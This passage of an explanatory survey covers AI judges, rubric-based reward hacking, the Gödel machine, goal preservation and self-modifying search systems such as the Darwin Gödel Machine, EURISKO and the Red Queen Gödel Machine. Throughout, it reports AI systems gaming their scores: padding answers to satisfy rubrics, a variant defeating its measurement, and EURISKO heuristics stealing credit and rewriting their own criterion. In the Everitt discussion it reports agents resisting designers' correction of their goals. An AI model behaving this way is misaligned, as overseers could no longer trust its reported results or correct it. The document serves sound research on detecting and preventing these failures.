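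An agreement figure also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that all three judges it tested agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules didn't specify how to assess the reasoning, the three examiners split between two sensible readings, but nearly all of the 26 AI judges adopted the majority's reading. Choosing the judge that best matches a panel would therefore tend to eliminate the minority view, which may be sound.

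Getting AI judges to agree with each other doesn't help much. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without any human verdicts made the judges agree more with one another but not with people.

### What happens when a search optimizes the evaluator

Good agreement on a fixed set of candidates doesn't show that a search can safely optimize an evaluator, because the search changes the candidates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts,

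J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the true quality, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. At first, a search can raise the score by making candidates better. When that becomes difficult, exploiting B may be easier. A search that maximized the bakery formula would arrive at one-colour, perfectly legible logos, which might all be plain black lettering.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimization, in 2023. It is a case of Goodhart's law. They used one large preference model in place of people, trained smaller models on its verdicts, and optimized answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they simply picked the best of *n* answers, the large model's score roughly followed

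d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Halving β would therefore let a search go twice as far before quality began to fall, but the fall would still come.

Rubrics behave similarly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and scientific questions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against a rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Every 20 steps, the team had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from a different benchmark. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to use on every answer.

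In the main medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. A judge that was too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount couldn't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

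Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" every time, whatever the answer says. They therefore leave out a random 30 to 50% of the requirements at each step, so that no single trick always works. In the largest model's scientific run, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the peak was 67.5% without this change and 69.8% with it, so stopping near the peak would have helped more. The training score, however, doesn't show when the peak occurs.

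### Faults in the judge and faults in the rubric

A stronger judge solves part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with a weak judge and with a strong one, then checked the results with a panel of three leading models. In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of requirements newly counted as met that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of a requirement's two conditions.

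The strong judge didn't protect against gaps in the rubric. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they examined went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. With this weighting, adding material is a good way to raise the score, even when some of it is wrong.

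The panel consists of AI models too, so its preference for the untrained model doesn't show what people would prefer. The experiment used one training run per setting and didn't test the explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics. Still, the same models reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, which is hard to attribute to a weak judge.

Several methods can reduce the damage. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a second judge that doesn't see the rubric determines how much weight the rubric score should get in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how much less likely the model was to write a given answer when it wasn't shown the rubric than when it was. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

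### Should a rubric be the live score?

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to distil a model-graded rubric into a fixed function rather than score candidates live with the raw rubric, which is "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack". Yet training on model-graded rubric scores has become standard for tasks where no program can check the answer, according to Yang and colleagues.

Distilling a rubric makes it faster and more repeatable, but it is less clear that this prevents reward hacking. The smaller preference models in Gao's experiments were already fixed functions, and search still exploited them. Yang and colleagues got better results by making the score less fixed.

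The advice and the research are compatible if a rubric can withstand a limited amount of optimization. In the medical run, about 240 steps brought real improvement, as measured by the stronger judge. AlphaEvolve may reach the limit sooner, because it can keep a single program that the judge happens to overrate, whereas training has to raise the average score over thousands of questions. To test this, researchers could run the same search with the raw rubric and with the distilled function, and have experts compare the best candidates at regular intervals. Until then, it is probably safest to search with an evaluator that needs little compute and use a better, independent one to decide when to stop.

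### Ordering evaluators by reliability

Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI ranks learned judges third among four kinds of evaluator. Formal verifiers such as Lean come first, followed by execution feedback from tests and compilers, which they consider reliable but incomplete. A model's own confidence or consistency comes last because it is the easiest signal to obtain and to game. For example, a system that rewards itself for being confident gives too much reward to its confident mistakes.

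The survey finds that systems with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for instance, use the two most reliable kinds of evaluator. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems right because the tasks also differ. A formal verifier works only on problems that someone has already stated exactly, and such problems may be easier to make progress on for other reasons.

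The survey cites an experiment in *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) as evidence about the bottom of the ordering. Three small models from different companies worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions, and revised each of their own answers ten times. The amount of text changed per revision fell by 55% between the first rounds and rounds six and seven. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code stayed level or dropped slightly, so finding the right answers doesn't explain the smaller changes.

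In other runs, DeVilling added one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual check. The amount of change then rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring forward movement, but the figure measures only how much the text changed, and a model can rewrite a great deal without getting closer to a correct answer. The evidence that self-criticism alone stalled is stronger than the evidence that a single check fixed it. The models were small ones from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current systems can criticise their own work.

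### Revising the rubric as the agent improves

A rubric can also become outdated. As an agent improves, it stops making the mistakes that the rubric describes and starts to fail in other ways. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, address this with RuHarness, a system that revises its rubric in every round while it improves an agent's scaffold. The model's weights stay the same. Each round has five steps:

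1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system writes a report on each failure.
2. It turns failures that recur across tasks into new requirements. One might be that the agent must read a file before overwriting it.
3. A judge checks every run against the old and new requirements without knowing whether the run succeeded.
4. The system ranks the requirements by how well they distinguish failed runs from successful ones and how many current failures they cover, among other things. It sets aside those whose failures no longer occur, but can bring them back.
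5. Guided by the ten highest-ranked requirements, it proposes up to three changed scaffolds and tests them on separate validation tasks. It adopts the best one only if its score beats the current scaffold's by more than a set margin.

The team tested RuHarness with two models on tasks that included web research, mathematics, programming and office work. The table gives average scores on test tasks that were not used in the improvement.

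| Model | Original agent | Best rival method | RuHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.5 | 32.7 | 38.0 |

RuHarness led the best rival by 4.5 and 5.3 points on new tasks, but by only 1.7 and 2.7 points on the tasks the systems had practised on. The gains therefore don't seem to come from fitting the practice tasks more closely.

RuHarness uses the rubric to propose changes, but selects scaffolds by their scores on validation tasks. A change that met the ten requirements without improving the agent's work would fail on those tasks. This makes it much safer to let the system rewrite its own rubric, but it requires a separate score. The bakery has no validation tasks, so the owner would still have to judge the logos.

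## When the system can change its own criterion

RuHarness can't change the validation scores that determine which scaffolds survive, and many self-modifying systems have the same limit. Other systems can change their criterion too, and then something has to decide which of those changes to keep.

| Where the criterion is | What decides whether a change stays | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside anything the system can alter | A fixed test | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) |
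| Inside the system, which may alter it | The criterion in force before the change | Gödel machine (2003) |
| Inside the system, and meant to change | A more stable standard, such as a set of human verdicts | Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) |

The names refer to the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired the oldest of the three designs.

### The Gödel machine

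Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of its initial program deals with the environment, and another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. Typically, the utility at time *t* is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at time *T*:

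u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program).

Once the machine finds one, it runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Every change, including a new utility function, has to pass the same test, which the old utility function defines.

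Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the proof has to account for later opportunities. If the machine has a million steps left and earns one point every 100 steps, it will earn 10,000 points by keeping its current program throughout. A rewrite that takes 10,000 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then doubles the rate would raise the total to 19,800. But if waiting another 1,000 steps would turn up a rewrite that triples the rate, and switching now would rule it out, then waiting would earn nearly 30,000 points and there is no proof that switching now is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its utility function and consistent axioms.

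Such proofs are rarely available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must forgo some good rewrites. It must also forgo those it can't prove in the time it has. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a change that makes a subroutine twice as fast with negligible overhead. Most changes to an AI agent are harder to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms that predict how the tool will affect a large language model's behavior.

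Even a valid proof doesn't show whether the utility function is good. If the function counted only the tests that a program passes, the machine might be able to prove that it should stop writing documentation.

### Why a system might keep its goals

The Gödel machine judges a new goal by its old one, which suggests that it would seldom adopt a new goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that something similar applies to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless their designers counteract it. The argument has three premises:

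1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
2. It can predict that a different goal would lead it to act differently later.
3. It judges those later actions by the goal it has now.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. A future spent burning books is terrible by the agent's present goal, so the agent will avoid the change.

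He also lists three exceptions. A goal can refer to itself, as when an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero. Storing a very large utility function may take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. An agent may also benefit from adopting a desire for revenge and letting its rivals know, because the threat then becomes credible. Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much, but finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

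Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step, their agent chooses both an action and its utility function for the next step. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

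Whether the agent makes this change depends on how it values the future. Suppose each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, and proper play earns an average utility of 0.5 per step. Proper play is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. After the change, the agent rates every move equally, so it plays worse and earns only 0.1 per step by the original measure.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Result |
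|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | It changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its play will stay the same | 5 | 5 | It is indifferent, and may change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how it will really play | 5 | 1.4 | It keeps its goal |

The 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the current move, which the agent still chooses properly, and 0.9 for all the later ones.

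Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. The argument fails for the hedonistic agent because it doesn't judge the future by its present goal, and for the ignorant agent because it doesn't foresee the effect of the change. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally may still rewrite itself, but every later version will act optimally according to the original utility function.

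This theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs, so a realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

Keeping the original goal is also a drawback if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop that learning. In either case, the goal would continue to lack any requirement the designers forgot.

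An evolutionary search can't protect its criterion this way because it has no foresight. If it scored each variant with that variant's own copy of the scoring code, a variant whose copy always returned 1 would win, and the search would fail in the same way as the hedonistic agent. The simplest protection is to keep the scoring code where no variant can edit it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

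1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents are more likely to be picked, and those with many children less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
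4. If the child solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140 for a more accurate score.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came entirely from the code around it. For example, the agents began viewing selected lines instead of whole files, and began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

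Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded both. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent built only on the latest working version. They were also worse when the original agent made all the modifications, because the gains soon tapered off.

Most of the improvement seems to be real, although some of it could come from fitting the test tasks, since the same tasks guided the selection. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, even though Polyglot wasn't used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved code scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original code scored 19.0%.

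The benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed outside the code that the agents could modify. That stops an agent from redefining success, but it doesn't make the score trustworthy. In a separate experiment, one variant reached a perfect score by defeating the measurement. A fixed criterion also keeps any faults it started with, and Lo and Zhao's theorem shows that more search can't remove them.

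### Scoring the agent or its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting its own code is a programming task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, by checking how well an agent's own score predicted the best score among its descendants.

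They also tried a pooled score, the share of all attempts by an agent and its descendants that succeeded. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and each of its three children solves 24, while agent B solves 24 and each of its three children solves 33. A scores higher on its own, 50% to 40%, but B has the higher pooled score, 51% to 42.5%.

The table shows the correlations with the best descendant's score. In the weighted figures, a prediction counts for more if it is based on more test results.

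| Score used for the prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pooled score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled score, because including it would have given away part of the answer. An agent's own score was a weak predictor throughout, since even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The pooled score did better in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench was small without the weighting.

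The Huxley–Gödel Machine uses the pooled score to choose parents. Its best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 53.3%. That is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. The saving in computing time, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, is more convincing.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be. The result assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The pooled score is a rough estimate of how good the best descendant would be.

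A good agent to use is therefore not necessarily a good one to breed from, and the right score depends on how many rounds of search remain. An agent's potential beyond its immediate children is irrelevant when one round is left, but it may matter more than the agent's current abilities when a hundred remain.

Measuring that potential directly is harder than measuring task performance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes comparisons in which an older and a newer improver start from the same material. A similar test of the AIDE² system compared an agent that the system had discovered with one that people had engineered. Each served as the improver in three runs, and they ended with scores of 0.780 and 0.782, which the system's developers call inconclusive. Another system, STOP, produced a better improver with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

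*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. It developed ways to measure its own performance and diagnose its faults without being instructed to. However, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that selection and evaluation stayed outside the self-modification loop in the main *Hyperagents* experiments. The system's own measurements could influence which changes it proposed, but they didn't decide which variants survived.

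### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO had much more control over its own standards. It grew out of AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of AM's heuristics suggested what to investigate, and others judged the results for utility and "interestingness". Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO therefore investigated, varied and judged heuristics as well.

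Each concept in EURISKO, including each heuristic, had a numerical "Worth" that the program could change. The journalist George Johnson gives an example from Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. In simulated battles, ships could easily carry enough armour to protect them against energy guns, so EURISKO lowered the gun's Worth from 500 to 100, on a scale that went up to 1,000. Each concept also had a record of its creator. At first these records all named Lenat, but gradually more of them named heuristics.

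These records created a loophole. Lenat found that one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum Worth without discovering anything. It looked for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of creators.

Lenat later recalled a worse failure, in which EURISKO changed the criterion itself. It altered its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and could then meet the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. He had to add a rule against this that the program couldn't modify.

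EURISKO nevertheless designed a fleet that won the national Traveller championship in 1981. The fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of a single class. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982. The simulated battles gave it a test that didn't depend on its own Worth values, but Lenat was also selecting. About every 12 hours of computing, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program. The victories are therefore poor evidence that a system can manage its own criterion unaided.

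### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also changes its evaluators during a search, but only at set times and by a fixed rule. Each member of its archive contains agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and agents that evaluate the results, such as by reviewing those papers. Another agent edits the code of both.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the work while the system develops possible replacements and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. At the end of the epoch, the system selects the evaluator with the best anchor score, keeping the current one if there is a tie. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because adding up scores from two different criteria would be meaningless.

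The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so a short lucky streak has little effect. At the 5th percentile, for example, the estimate is about 0.53 for an evaluator that gets 8 out of 10 verdicts right and about 0.73 for one that gets 80 out of 100 right.

After erasing scores, the system has to score some work again. To limit this rescoring, it makes each epoch longer than the last. If the total number of evaluations doubles from one checkpoint to the next, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 extra ones. If the system rescored everything after each evaluation, it would need about 500,000.

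The guarantee has two parts. Because the criterion is fixed within an epoch, each epoch is an ordinary search, and the mathematical analysis of the Huxley–Gödel Machine applies to it under the same assumptions. The other part concerns the change of evaluator. If Q is an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor and every estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, each replacement must do better on those examples than the evaluator it replaces. Neither result guarantees that the anchor represents what people want, or that an evaluator with a better anchor score will guide the search to better work.

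The table compares the system with a version of the Huxley–Gödel Machine whose evaluators do not change. DeepSWE is a set of long software-engineering tasks.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator | Who judged the final work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed | Tests |
| Polyglot | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed | Tests |
| Writing scientific papers | 21.8% accepted | 38.8% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
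| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 3.73, or 4.33 after a longer search | Three AI graders |

The DeepSWE result is the strongest evidence because the final score came from tests the search hadn't used. Tests also guided the fixed-evaluator search, so the evolving code reviewer helped even where an automatic criterion already existed.

Only AI reviewers judged the papers, and one of these reviewers came from the same search. Without that reviewer, the new system's acceptance rate would still be higher, at 42.0% compared with 25.7%. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting only 2% of the new system's papers and another accepting 81%.

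The proof results are less impressive. The new system scored 4.33, and a pipeline that people had designed for Olympiad problems scored 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. The pipeline also got full marks on more of the proofs, 55.0% against 48.3%. When Iacob and colleagues left the grader out of their own search, the two systems were practically level.

The system depends on judgments that people made beforehand, whereas EURISKO needed a person to inspect its heuristics every 12 hours. Paper reviewers are checked against past decisions to accept or reject papers, proof graders against marks that people gave to Olympiad proofs, and code reviewers against earlier decisions about which patches to accept. The system can replace an evaluator, but it can't change these judgments or the rule for using them.

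Iacob and colleagues suspect that a fixed benchmark limits how good an evaluator can become, so they added another test in two of the domains. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. So when the new system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, though it was less accurate than the more lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

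This correction is based on the researchers' belief that the old reviewer was wrong to accept those papers. Some of them may have been good, and a reviewer that rejected a good one would still have earned the reward. The anchor only contains verdicts on other papers, so someone would have to read the AI-written ones to discover such a mistake.

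## Deciding which questions are worth asking

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace the reviewer that scores its papers, but people decided that it should write papers. That decision is an example of direction-setting, which means deciding which questions or goals are worth pursuing before anyone scores a candidate answer. The bakery's owner also set a direction by deciding to get a new logo, though the money might have been better spent toward a second oven.

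In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into two parts. The first is judging a direction already proposed, which works like any other evaluation because there is a candidate the evaluator can be right or wrong about. The second is producing the range of possible questions and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. Scoring answers doesn't help with this second part, because it starts from a question that has already been chosen.

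Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for a system that keeps improving its answers to a question that no longer matters. Suppose a town uses an evolutionary search to improve its bus timetable, and the score is the share of commuters who reach the business district by 9 a.m. The score was a good one when the town chose it, because nearly all the passengers were commuters. Ten years later, most office staff work from home, and the people who need buses are going to the hospital in the middle of the day. The search still finds better timetables for the remaining commuters. The score is accurate and keeps rising, and no timetable has exploited a loophole, so nothing in the system's records shows a problem.

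A system can sometimes detect other faults by itself. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that spent several weeks improving a language model without human help. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while results on an outside test were not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. But the outside test had already defined the goal. The bus system could similarly detect that its simulated arrival times no longer matched the real ones, but not that arriving by 9 a.m. had become unimportant.

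The town could add a broader score, such as the satisfaction of all passengers, and use it to check whether the commuter score was still useful. That would probably catch the problem eventually, although it would leave out people who had given up on buses. But the broader score can go out of date too, and a person or another check has to detect this.

Chen and colleagues propose giving systems deliberately outdated objectives and recording whether they detect the problem. One measure would be how much evidence a system needs before it abandons an objective after circumstances change. Another would be whether it ever drops a line of work whose score is still rising and is later shown to have been right. Chen and colleagues believe researchers could build such a benchmark now, but knew of none in July 2026.

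### Judging a proposal before anyone tests it

There is much more evidence on how well AI models judge proposals. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether the experiments in a research plan could properly test its hypothesis. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from other qualities. They kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed, labelled those with high soundness scores sound and those with low scores unsound, and excluded those in between. A language model then cut each paper down to a proposal without results. This gave 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

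The models were much too favourable. On average, they approved 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound ones. The table shows what would happen if a laboratory used a model with these average error rates to filter all 1,099 proposals.

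| Filter | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Unsound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 458 | 641 | 42% |
| Model with standard instructions | 339 | 588 | 37% |
| Model with strict instructions | 91 | 232 | 28% |

With standard instructions, the filter would hardly raise the share of sound proposals. Strict instructions would raise it more, but the laboratory would lose 409 sound proposals. Some models did better than average. With strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the unsound proposals and approved 66% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 did about as well with standard instructions, but with strict ones it rejected every proposal.

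The conference reviewers had seen each study's results, which may have exposed flaws that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals using the same information the models had. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

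SoundnessBench does not assess novelty or importance, so a flawless plan to answer a question nobody cares about would count as sound. The benchmark covers only one part of judging a research direction, and probably the easiest part to agree on.

### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

Newer models do very well at a different part of research. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. Each task comes with a goal and a score.

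The AI model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needed 20 to reach the same result, the model's efficiency would be 2.

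Claude Opus 5.5 had an average efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Among leading models, this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months.

The experts still did some things better. The best of them first measured how much a result varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found none with a component entirely new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. The lack of new components may have more to do with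 what people can invent in 40 hours of computing.

Four of the tasks had a second version that hid the score and told the model only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts always worked with the score visible. The models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt, and Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test contained. Working out how to measure progress is a small step toward setting a direction, but Jaffe and Sherburn still chose the problems. They say TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

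### What questions do AI systems come up with?

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closer to measuring the range of questions that AI systems produce. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals based on the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. As a baseline, they measured how closely the human papers matched one another.

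On average, the AI proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. They often addressed the same problems, but rarely with the same concrete approaches and plans. Sets of proposals up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a direction into an approach, more than finding the direction.

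What people did next is a doubtful standard for judging research questions. If a whole field suffers from frame lock-in, a system with the same fixation will score well. The oldest model in the study, Llama 4 Scout, often matched human ideas better than newer ones did, so the measure doesn't simply follow ability. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhong and colleagues partly address the first objection by having experts review proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that few were overlooked opportunities. However, the experts may share their field's blind spots.

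*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares AI ideas with published papers. It reports that AI ideas are reasonable but cover a narrower range and cluster around certain kinds of opportunity. This matters for an evolutionary search because selection can only act on questions that have been proposed.

Agents can nevertheless keep working without being told what to ask. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a scope, sometimes a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and the agents chose their own questions within it. Within weeks, they had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. Nobody has yet established how many of the agents' questions were worth asking.

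### Interestingness as a criterion

If a program could score how interesting a question is, it could choose questions as easily as it chooses circle packings. Douglas Lenat tried to build such a program in the 1970s with AM, the predecessor of EURISKO. AM started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with a numerical priority, and worked on the task with the highest priority.

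One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. After AM had defined the divisors of a number, this led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It also found that numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, are all perfect squares. Unexpected connections like this raised a concept's interest rating, so AM spent more time on it. It later conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which mathematicians had known for centuries. But Lenat had written the rules for what counted as interesting, and AM, unlike the later EURISKO, couldn't revise them.

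A simpler approach is to reward whatever is new or hard to predict, as novelty search does with new behaviours. But a system that seeks out what it can't predict may end up watching a television that shows only static, because every image is different, even though it learns nothing from them. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

OMNI, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for an agent to practise in a simulated world. It first looks for tasks on which the agent is making progress. Progress alone isn't enough, because an agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood could then make progress on collecting two, three, four and so on. OMNI therefore gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to pick the interesting tasks from the rest. The model was trained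 on a great deal of human writing, so it tends to pick something like building a table over collecting a fifth piece of wood.

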